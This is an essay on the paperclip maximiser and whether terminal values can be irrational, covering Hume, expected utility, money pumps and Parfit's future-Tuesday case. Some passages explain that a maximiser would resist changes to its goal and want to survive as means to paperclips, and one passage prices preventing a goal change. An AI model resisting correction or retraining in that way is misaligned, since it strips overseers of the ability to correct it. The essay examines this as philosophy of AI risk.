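# Paperclip maximisers and the rationality of terminal values

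## The two thought experiments and the terms needed to discuss them

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips, which it wants for its own sake. Writers on artificial intelligence usually picture it as a machine far more capable than any person, which turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips or factories for making them. They have used it since the early 2000s, chiefly as a warning about powerful machines. It also raises a problem in the theory of rationality that would remain even if nobody ever built such a machine. The maximiser reasons well, knows a great deal and wastes nothing, yet its aim strikes most people as absurd. The problem is whether the aim itself is irrational, or whether the word "irrational" applies only to the way an agent pursues its aims.

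The problem is easier to see in a variant where an agent could turn Jupiter, which is uninhabited, into paperclips. Would it be rational to do so?

### Origin and renaming

The best-known early statement of the paperclip maximiser is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, might differ from human beings. Bostrom writes that its motives need not resemble ours. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The second mention is in a discussion of risk, where a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, and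 the machine starts converting first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

It is less clear who had the idea first. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an old wiki entry from the discussion forum where much of this debate took place, credits Bostrom's paper. The edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* shows that later editors moved the credit to conversations in about 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and then to Yudkowsky alone, for a message on the Extropians mailing list. Both men were using the image by 2003, and no argument about the maximiser depends on which of them thought of it. Forum members also turned the maximiser into a comic character, Clippy, named after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

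LessWrong's entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, and a historical note explains why. The entry describes an agent that fills the universe with molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. Many readers had taken the story to be about a machine whose owners told it to make paperclips. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure, in which the builders specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the builders aim at one goal but the machine's internal processes produce a different one that looks arbitrary to humans. The new name discourages the first reading because no owner would order squiggles.

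The second reading has not displaced the first. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun still introduces the thought experiment as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" that receives a single objective. The first reading is also defensible, since Bostrom's programmers, who make a mistake in designing a goal system, fit it at least as well as they fit the second. The historical note is good evidence of what Yudkowsky intended, but weaker evidence of what the example meant to everyone else who used it.

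The puzzle about rationality needs a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake, rather than one that makes them to obey an instruction. A LessWrong post, *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, imagines such a machine, called Mary, and a user called John. John asks for ten paperclips, and Mary ignores him and makes mountains of them. He asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and she makes paperclips again. A machine that made paperclips only because John had asked would want to do as he says, and it would stop when he told it to. It makes no difference to the puzzle whether Mary came to want paperclips through a careless instruction, a quirk of training or a deliberate experiment.

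### A warning and a test

When used as a warning, the paperclip maximiser supports a prediction that requires someone to build a machine with such a goal, the machine to become powerful, and its pursuit of the goal to use up things that people need. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes a list in which Yudkowsky separates two of the ideas involved. The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, so a maximiser that hated no one would still have a use for the atoms in human bodies. In reply to the orthogonality thesis, Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to know whether he agreed. A critic can attack the warning at any of these points, for instance by arguing that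 no company would release a machine with so simple a goal.

That objection does not undermine the maximiser as a test of what rationality requires. Like a philosopher's imagined evil genius or perfect liar, the maximiser isolates one feature so that we can judge it alone, in this case an odd aim in an otherwise excellent reasoner. That judgement does not depend on how likely anyone is to meet such an agent.

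An early exchange shows the second use. In February 2004, Keith Henson suggested on a mailing list that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might change its plans. It might switch from metal to plastic, or to report covers because they hold papers better, and might eventually abandon paper and make magnetic storage. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied: "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" He meant the question seriously, and asked what else could matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. Henson had treated the clip as a tool, and anyone who wants a tool has a reason to prefer a better one, but the maximiser has no further purpose for a better tool to serve. Yudkowsky added the warning that a person who wants anything besides paperclips should not build such a machine, which is a separate point from his question.

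Yudkowsky's question shows that one familiar criticism, that clips are a poor way of keeping papers together, does not apply to the mind he describes. It leaves open whether that mind is rational. The LessWrong entry goes further. It grants that the maximiser's behaviour may look like "super-stupidity", and answers that it would be stupidity in a human, because a human who behaved this way would lose love, life, variety and much else that humans want. The maximiser wants none of those things, so it fails at nothing it cares about. This answer assumes that an agent's own wants are the only standard for judging it, and much of the philosophical dispute is over that assumption.

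### The Jupiter case

People might object to a maximiser that consumes the Earth both on the grounds that its aim is senseless and on the grounds that it kills everyone. A reader who calls such an agent irrational may be horrified by the killing and mistake that horror for a judgement about the aim. The Jupiter case has no victims, because nobody lives there and we may suppose that the agent leaves the rest of the solar system alone.

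Astronomers would still lose an object of study, people who enjoy the night sky would lose one of its brightest lights, and later generations might have found a better use for the material. The pure form of the case requires the further assumption that nobody minds these losses or ever will. This separates the question of whether the aim is irrational from the question of whether pursuing it harms anyone. If the project still seems irrational when nobody is harmed, the fault must lie in the aim or in the agent's reasoning.

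The project seems mad partly because of its scale. Jupiter has a mass of about 1.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms. This agrees with Crossfield's educational handout *Meet Jupiter!*, which gives the planet more than 300 times the mass of the Earth (about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms). At one gram per clip, Jupiter would yield about 1.9 × 10³⁰ paperclips, or more than 2 × 10²⁰ for every person alive, which is far more than anyone could use.

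As Crossfield notes, Jupiter consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, whereas ordinary paperclips are steel, which is mostly iron. Making the 1.9 × 10³⁰ clips would therefore require an agent that can fuse light nuclei into heavy ones on the scale of a planet. (Fusion would turn roughly one per cent of the mass into energy, too little to matter here.) An agent without that ability would have to use the small share of heavier elements, or accept clips of some other substance, and would end up with far fewer. A sensible maximiser would check this before it began, since Jupiter's chemistry affects whether the plan would work. But someone who thinks the aim absurd would think it just as absurd if the planet were solid iron.

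### Terminal and instrumental value

Both thought experiments rest on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates it with someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket. They need to drive there, so they put their car keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza by telephone. They stop wanting the keys once the keys no longer lead to chocolate, but they still want chocolate.

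The keys had instrumental value, which is the value a thing has to an agent as a means to something else. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake (Bostrom calls this a "final goal"). The difference is easy to miss in English because people use the same verb for both. The essay's example is a man who wants to give his sister penicillin and wants to save her life. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, but his wish to save her would not have changed.

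Instrumental values depend on beliefs about what leads to what, so a change in those beliefs can reverse them. Two people who disagree about whether a ban on guns would reduce crime may both want less crime and differ only about the facts, in which case evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. If people differ in their terminal values, they might still disagree just as much after agreeing on every fact about consequences. In practice it is hard to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or terminal values, because people seldom know the full structure of their own wants. Even "less crime" is probably a means to something else, such as longer and happier lives.

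Unlike a person, the paperclip maximiser has only one terminal value, and it wants everything else as a means to that end. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. The robot would step out of the way of a truck even if it had no fear of death, because it would notice that it can't fetch coffee if it is crushed. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would want to survive, and would want energy, machinery and a thorough knowledge of nuclear physics, without caring about any of them for their own sake.

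### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest utility function for a paperclip maximiser is the number of paperclips that ever exist. "Utility" here refers only to what the agent prefers and, where risk is involved, how strongly. It does not mean usefulness or pleasure.

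An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will bring about, so it has to weigh outcomes by their probability. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the possible outcomes, of the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

*a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and that of withholding it is 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility gives her the drug. The function U represents the terminal value. Instrumental values are a by-product of the probabilities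 and have no separate term. They are a shortcut for planning, which an agent should drop whenever it stops leading to the goal.

The same calculation applies to Jupiter, with invented figures. Suppose an agent can either attempt the conversion, with a 1 per cent chance of success and no clips if it fails, or run a factory that is certain to produce 10¹⁵ clips. For the maximiser, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1.9 × 10³⁰, or 1.9 × 10²⁸, and the factory only 10¹⁵. A stationer facing the same choice wants clips for holding documents together. If 10¹² documents in the world need a clip, clips beyond that number add nothing. The attempt is then worth 0.01 × 10¹² = 10¹⁰ to the stationer and the factory is worth 10¹², so the stationer should choose the factory. The maximiser and the stationer agree on every fact and probability, make no arithmetic mistakes, and differ only in their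 utility functions.

Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and a common argument confuses the two. It claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness. If someone points out that mothers have died to save their children, the reply is that such a mother must have valued the choice itself, or the feeling of importance that went with it. Yudkowsky objects that this reply shifts from the outcomes the mother wanted to the way she ranked her actions. Any agent of this kind chooses the action it ranks highest, so the fact that she did so reveals nothing about what she wanted. She wanted her son to live, which is a fact about the world and not about her state of mind. Similarly, the maximiser wants paperclips, not the belief that there are paperclips or satisfaction at the thought of them, so a convincing illusion of a converted Jupiter would be worth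 nothing to it.

### Three standards of rationality

Calling the Jupiter project irrational could mean several things. It could mean that the agent lacks epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. An agent that believed Jupiter was a ball of iron, despite everything astronomers have measured, would fail by this standard. It could instead mean that the agent lacks instrumental rationality, which is choosing the means that best serve one's terminal values, given one's beliefs. A maximiser that knew all about Jupiter and still settled for the factory in the example above would fail by this standard, and so would a stationer who gambled on the planet.

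A maximiser that commits neither error can still seem flawed, and people who think so usually have in mind a further standard, substantive rationality, which means wanting what there is reason to want. If this standard exists, a maximiser could believe only what the evidence supports, choose its means perfectly and still be irrational, because nothing about paperclips makes them worth wanting for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard exists, and those who follow David Hume hold that it does not. The Jupiter case isolates this disagreement because the agent has its facts right, its plan is sound and nobody gets hurt.

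The two examples raise three questions. Can a terminal value itself be irrational, or only the beliefs and plans around it? What do the examples show about intelligence, in particular whether a very capable mind could have and keep an aim like this one? And does trade change the answer, given that people who don't care about paperclips might make them for a maximiser that paid well, and a maximiser might spare Jupiter for a high enough price?

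## Why rationality is said to depend on terminal values

Followers of Hume hold that turning Jupiter into paperclips is rational for an agent that wants paperclips and irrational for an agent that does not. They also deny that the want itself can be rational or irrational. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning can show only that a belief is false or badly supported, or that a plan is a poor way of reaching its goal.
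2. A terminal value is neither a belief nor a plan.
3. So reasoning cannot show that a terminal value is mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Almost everyone accepts a weaker claim, that what you should do depends partly on what you want. For example, someone who dislikes chocolate has no reason to drive to the supermarket for it. A person can accept this weaker claim and still think some wants are senseless, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did.

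### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume disputes the common view that reason and passion conflict and that people ought to follow reason. He uses "passion" for every emotion and desire, calm or violent. He argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and therefore cannot oppose a passion.

On Hume's account, people reason either about abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone; a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes does guide action, but only if the person already cares about one of the things it connects. If you are indifferent to both ore and steel, learning that a furnace turns one into the other gives you no motive to act. Only an impulse can oppose another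 impulse, and reasoning produces none of its own. Hume therefore concluded that reason is, and ought only to be, the "slave of the passions".

That argument is about what moves people, but Hume has another, more important for the maximiser, about what can count as a mistake. An idea can be false because it copies something and may not match the original, but he claims that a passion copies nothing. His anger is simply a state he is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and such states are neither true nor false. He concludes that a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason.

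This claims too much. Anger is usually anger at someone, and a want for paperclips is about paperclips. But the argument can still work with the weaker claim that wants cannot be false. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen, which makes the belief that Jupiter consists of paperclips false, but does not make the want for Jupiter to consist of paperclips false, even though both are about the same state of affairs. An opponent would have to say that wanting a thing for its own sake includes a judgement that the thing is worth wanting, and that such judgements can be false.

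Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar in an empty house. Or the person may be mistaken about causes and choose means that cannot achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, the longing stops once someone convinces him that it isn't. Where there is no mistake of either kind, the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" the passion. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater.

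Hume claims only that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He does not claim that the preference is rational, since on his view reason can neither justify nor condemn it. A strict Humean should therefore call the maximiser's aim neither rational nor irrational, and apply those terms only to the beliefs and choices that go with it. We can still call a man with Hume's example preference monstrous without calling him illogical.

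Hume also suggests why such an aim looks irrational. Some desires, such as kindness to children or a general liking for what is good, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. On this account, someone who finds the Jupiter project senseless calmly wants other things and mistakes that desire for a judgement of reason. This may be right, but it only weakly supports the argument, because someone who had correctly spotted a fault in the aim would feel just as calm.

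Writers on AI have adopted Hume's view. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) discuss it alongside the orthogonality thesis, and expect a machine to use its intelligence to pursue its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. This prediction depends on Hume's claim about what motivates an agent. His claim that a terminal value cannot be a mistake would not be enough to support it, because a machine might drop a goal without finding any mistake in it.

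### What the utility axioms require

Both of the faults that Hume recognises involve a false judgement. Modern decision theory adds inconsistency among preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between options, where an option may be a gamble with known probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
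- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided that the other 70 per cent brings the same result either way. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

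Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks its options as if by expected utility, for some utility function. Conversely, any agent that ranks options by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Continuity makes it possible to assign a number to each outcome's utility. For example, suppose the worst outcome, no clips, has a utility of 0 and the best, all of Jupiter in clips, has a utility of 1. If an agent likes having half of Jupiter in clips exactly as much as a 71 per cent chance of having all of it and a 29 per cent chance of having none, then half of Jupiter has a utility of 0.71 for that agent.

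The axioms apply in the same way whatever the outcomes are. Suppose a woman's preferences satisfy the axioms, and she prefers Jupiter intact to Jupiter turned into paperclips. If we swap those two outcomes wherever they occur in her preferences, the new preferences have the same pattern as the old, so they satisfy the axioms too. We could do the same with any other pair of outcomes. The axioms therefore allow any outcome to be at the top of an agent's ranking, however silly it is.

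The axioms of decision theory permit any terminal value, but this does not prove Hume's conclusion that reason does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a "minimal account of rationality", which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Hume's conclusion needs the further premise that rational preference requires only consistency. Believers in substantive rationality reject that premise, and the mathematics does not support it.

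Philosophers also dispute the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never considered whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. She has no preference between them, but she isn't indifferent either, since an extra $100 for singing would not make her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, yet she seems rational.

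The best-known challenge to independence is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. In the first, an agent can have $100 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $500 million, an 89 per cent chance of $100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, it can have an 11 per cent chance of $100 million or a 10 per cent chance of $500 million. It seems reasonable to take the certain $100 million in the first choice and the chance of $500 million in the second. But the choices differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 89 per cent chance of $100 million, which by independence should make no difference. If x, y and z are the utilities of $500 million, $100 million and nothing, the safer option has the higher expected utility in each choice exactly when 0.11y is greater than 0.10x + 0.01z, so no utility function can yield both preferences.

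These disputes don't help a critic of the maximiser. Jane's case and the Allais paradox are both about the pattern of preferences, and the paradox could be restated with paperclips in place of dollars. Dropping independence or completeness allows more kinds of agent to count as rational, but it gives no reason to object to an agent that wants only paperclips.

### Three agents and two plans

An example shows how much the axioms leave to the agent's values. Suppose plan A has a 60 per cent chance of turning all of Jupiter into paperclips, and leaves the planet intact if it fails. Plan B is certain to convert half. An agent can also leave Jupiter alone. The table gives the expected utility of each option for three agents, where x is the fraction of the planet converted.

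| Agent | Utility function | Plan A | Plan B | Leave Jupiter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values every clip equally | x | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values each further clip less | √x | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Values planets intact | 1 − x | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first agent should choose plan A, the second should choose plan B, and the third should do nothing. Like the maximiser and the stationer, the three agents have all the same beliefs and differ only in what they value.

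The first two agents are both paperclip maximisers, since neither wants anything except paperclips and both always prefer more to fewer. Their choices differ only when there is risk, because the second half of Jupiter is worth less to the second agent than the first half. People treat money similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man might sensibly buy it, but a pauper should not. So what a maximiser ought to do depends on how fast the value of clips grows with their number, as well as on its wanting them. Mild diminishing returns would not change the choice. With a utility of x raised to the power 0.9, plan B has an expected utility of about 0.54, which is still lower than plan A's.

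### How a paperclip maximiser could still be irrational

On Hume's view, a maximiser can still act irrationally. Suppose repeated tests show that plan A works only 30 per cent of the time, but the agent that values every clip equally still believes it works 60 per cent of the time because it likes the plan. On the evidence, plan A has an expected utility of 0.3 and plan B has 0.5, so the agent picks the worse plan by its own standard. The modern standard for beliefs differs slightly from Hume's. He calls a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, whereas epistemic rationality requires only that beliefs fit the evidence. By the modern standard, an agent misled by careful tests would be mistaken but not irrational.

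The same agent might have sound beliefs but use wasteful means. If a third plan had the same 60 per cent chance of success as plan A but wasted a tenth of the planet's material, its expected utility would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. An agent that knowingly chose it over plan A would be giving up clips for no purpose. Hume's text gives no clear ground for calling this choice unreasonable, because the agent has made no false judgement about causes. The usual modern standard of instrumental rationality is stricter on this point.

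Circular preferences are a less obvious fault. A maximiser could have them if it compared its options badly, though not if it ranked everything by expected clips, because numerical order cannot be circular. Suppose it has to choose among three mining sites, and compares each pair by whichever feature stands out. It prefers site A to site B because A has more metal, site B to site C because B is easier to dig, and site C to site A because C is nearer. It would give up 20 clips to act on any one of these preferences.

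A trader can exploit this with what decision theorists call a money pump. The agent starts with site A and 1,000 clips. The trader offers site C in exchange for site A and 20 clips, and the agent accepts, leaving it with 980. It then gives up 20 clips to swap C for B, and 20 more to swap B for A. It now has site A again but only 940 clips. Ten more rounds would take another 600.

These prices follow an example in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which a dean repeatedly takes $20 from a new professor who has circular preferences among three contracts. Gustafsson points out that losing money is irrational only for someone who prefers to have it. Taking dollars from a maximiser would therefore not show that it was irrational, unless it could have bought clips with them. This pump takes clips, so the maximiser ends up with less of the only thing it values.

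An agent that knew the trader's whole plan could protect itself. It would foresee that if it ever held B it would pay to return to A, so that accepting the second swap really means ending up with A and fewer clips. It prefers C to that, so it would make the first swap and refuse the second. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers, which catches even an agent that looks ahead:

1. The trader offers to stop dealing at once if the agent pays 20 clips, in which case it keeps site A.
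2. If it refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B and then stop.
3. If it refuses again, the trader offers to swap A for C.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and keeping A for 20 clips, and the agent prefers A even at that price. So it pays 20 clips for a site it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

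The fault in these cases is in how the preferences relate to each other. A maximiser that ranked the sites consistently would lose nothing to the trader, while a kind and cultured person with circular preferences could lose a lot.

### Reading values off choices

If an agent's values determine what is rational for it, and we infer its values from its choices, then any behaviour can seem rational. An observer who sees the agent throw away a tenth of Jupiter could conclude that it values waste. One who sees it give up 60 clips to get back to site A could conclude that it values the swaps, or that it treats "site A after three swaps" as a different and better outcome than "site A". With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, someone could describe every case of waste or circularity above as rational.

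According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome worries that the axioms would have no content if outcomes could be redescribed freely. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Gustafsson proposes a similar rule, which counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

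Both remedies work, but a follower of Hume cannot easily adopt either, because each requires a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about. That is a judgement about the content of preferences. Anyone who says it is irrational to care how many swaps came before has already accepted that some wants can be irrational, and will find it harder to explain why a want for paperclips cannot be.

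A follower of Hume has a better reply, which is that values are more than patterns of choice. Many economists treat preferences as a summary of behaviour, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains behaviour. On that view, there is a fact about what the agent wants, and its choices can fail to serve that want. If the agent wants to swap sites for its own sake, the trader is selling it something it values, and there is no pump. If it wants only clips, it has lost 60 of them. The observer may not be able to tell which is true from one afternoon of trading, but could find out more by offering the agent free swaps or examining how it makes decisions.

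This answers the objection for the paperclip maximiser, because its goal is stipulated in the thought experiment. The evidence is weaker for real people and machines, and an observer may often be unable to tell whether they have an odd value or a bad plan.

### A goal that changes at the year's end

A different objection concerns an agent whose terminal value is about to change. The forum post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an agent that wants to make cups but knows that on New Year's Eve it will start to want paperclips instead. The question is whether it should start a paperclip factory now or wait. Reversing the goals makes the argument easier to follow here, so suppose the agent wants paperclips until midnight on 31 December and cups from then on, and that it could start building a cup factory in early December.

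If the agent waits, it seems to ignore something it knows about its own future, which is not intelligent. If it builds now, it spends resources on cups when its terminal value is paperclips. The post concludes that intelligence and terminal values can conflict. If that were so, an agent's terminal values would not fully determine what is rational for it to do.

The puzzle arises because "it wants paperclips until midnight" could describe several different utility functions. Suppose that building the factory in December would use enough metal for 1,000 clips and yield 5,000 extra cups in January (these figures are invented).

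- An agent that in December values all the clips that will ever exist should not build, because it would lose 1,000 clips and gain nothing that it wants. It should also try to stop the change. If it would have made a million more clips with its old goal than with the new one, then preventing the change is worth any price below a million clips. Everitt and colleagues list this kind of goal preservation among the means that agents with very different goals would find useful.
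- An agent that values only the clips made before midnight should not build either, but it has no reason to resist the change.
- An agent that has all along valued clips before midnight and cups after it, counting one of each as equal, should build at once, for a net gain of 4,000. Its terminal value never changes. One reply to the post describes the agent in this way, and compares it to a factory with a production schedule.

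Each of these agents has a settled rational plan. The post reaches its conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to bring about desired outcomes and then counting cups as desired because the agent will want them in January. Another reply points out that the agent does not yet want them in December.

Another reply is that an agent whose terminal values change violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the axioms, as stated, apply to preferences at one time, and the agent's preferences may be consistent in December and, after they change, consistent again in January. Gustafsson, whose money pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout, sees nothing irrational in revising them.

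A trader could still profit from the change. In December the agent would sell its cup moulds for a single clip, and in January it would pay 1,000 cups to get them back. This resembles a money pump, but the victim of a money pump loses by a standard that it holds from beginning to end. Here the agent in December is glad of the clip and does not care about the cups, and the agent in January regrets a sale that its earlier self had every reason to make. They are more like two people with different interests than one person who has blundered. (A change of goal that other agents demand as part of a bargain is a different problem.)

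The case shows that "rational given its terminal values" is incomplete until we say whether only the agent's present values count or its later ones do too. Instrumental rationality is usually defined in terms of present values. Many people would also require prudence, meaning that an agent ought to care now about what it will want later, as a young person ought to save for old age even before wanting a pension. But this would be a requirement on what the agent wants, and Hume rejected something very close to it when he said that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater is not contrary to reason.

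## Whether a terminal value can itself be irrational

On Hume's view, someone who doesn't care about his own future pain makes no mistake of reason. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this cannot be right. He imagined a man who cares about his own pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would book an agonising operation for next Tuesday rather than a much milder one for Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

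Philosophers call this attitude future-Tuesday indifference. It yields an argument against Hume's followers:

1. If rationality requires only well-founded beliefs, sound plans and coherent preferences, this man is rational.
2. He is not rational.
3. So rationality requires something more.

The first premise is hard to fault. Suppose that on Monday the man's utility is minus the pain he will feel on days other than Tuesday. Nine units of pain on Tuesday then have a utility of 0 and one unit on Wednesday has a utility of −1, so he chooses Tuesday. If he ranks risky options by their expected utility, his preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A trader could still profit from him by charging a penny on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday and a fortune on Tuesday to call it off. But, like the trade in cup moulds, this exploits a change in what he wants, not an inconsistency.

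Parfit supports the second premise with the example of a man who prefers the worse of two pains only because it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit argues that this is no reason to prefer it.

Because the man might seem too bizarre to judge, Parfit adds two people who are closer to real ones. One counts any pain in the next twelve months in full and any later pain at half. Given a choice between two weeks of pain in 11 months' time and three weeks in 13 months' time, he picks the three weeks, because to him they count as only one and a half. The other gives generously to victims of fire and flood who live within a mile of his home, and hardly cares about those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit objects to the sharp line each of them draws, since it is hard to see why a pain should matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52. Many people care more about the near future than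 the distant future, and more about their neighbours than about strangers, and he does not claim that these attitudes are plainly irrational.

Parfit also rejects Hume's premise that reasoning can only find fault with beliefs and plans. He holds that people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire is irrational if it provides no reason to act on it. He uses "irrational" broadly, to mean open to rational criticism, and treats it as a matter of degree. Most of Hume's followers disagree with him on substance, because they think that wanting something is what gives a person a reason to pursue it. A follower who agreed that some desires give no good reason to act, but refused to call them irrational, would disagree with Parfit only about the word.

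### Street's defence of the coherent eccentric

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts the first premise and rejects the second. She defends "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly and rest on no error. According to the blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), she holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that there is such a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. An ideally coherent eccentric therefore has reason to pursue his strange aims. The paperclip maximiser is such an eccentric if it makes judgements about reasons at all.

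Street argues that such people seem irrational partly because we imagine them in too little detail. According to a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two ways of filling in the Tuesday case.

In the first, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he does not care about Tuesday's agony, but once Tuesday comes he cares about it a great deal. His Monday self schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to escape, almost as if a new person took over the body once a week. This makes our reaction hard to interpret, because we may be objecting to one self's cruelty to another.

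In the second case, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that some quirk of evolution has given him a weekly cycle in which pain stops troubling him. He feels the surgeon's knife but stays calm, like a monk walking on hot coals. If pain doesn't make him suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to have his operations then.

Chappell replies that Indy cares about a difference in how pain feels, which happens to follow the calendar, and is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and his preference refers to Tuesday itself. If he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, a pain on Tuesday would be as agonising to him as on any other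 day.

To tell the two apart, Chappell offers Indy a choice. A machine will make him suffer either intensely on Tuesday or moderately on Wednesday. If he picks Tuesday, the machine will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that his usual calm doesn't help. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

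This is a good reply to the second reading, but it has less force against the first, which is closer to what Parfit wrote. Parfit's man cares about his pain in the normal way while Tuesday lasts. The choice also doesn't show that a man who takes the Tuesday suffering is irrational. Chappell says only that he still seems irrational, which was Parfit's reason for the second premise. Hume's followers would say he seems that way because we have a calm desire to avoid pain. They can say that the man is coherent and that we should pity him. Many people will find that harder to accept than the same verdict on a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser never regrets making paperclips, while the man will object when Tuesday comes.

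### Three agents that want paperclips

If Parfit is right about Tuesdays, the paperclip maximiser may seem irrational too. To test this, imagine three agents that want nothing but paperclips. The first values all clips equally, the second values only clips made from Jupiter's matter, and the third values every clip except those made on a Tuesday.

The table shows whether each agent meets three possible requirements. The last column assumes that paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake, which is disputed.

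| Agent | Coherent preferences | No arbitrary lines between similar things | Wants only what is worth wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values all clips equally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Values only clips made from Jupiter | Yes | No | No |
| Values all clips except Tuesday's | Yes | No | No |

The third agent is the easiest to criticise. It gives full value to a clip finished a minute before midnight on Monday and none to an identical clip finished a minute after, so it would destroy a thousand of Tuesday's clips to save one of Monday's. Parfit objects to this pattern, in which concern depends on when or where a thing is rather than on what it is like.

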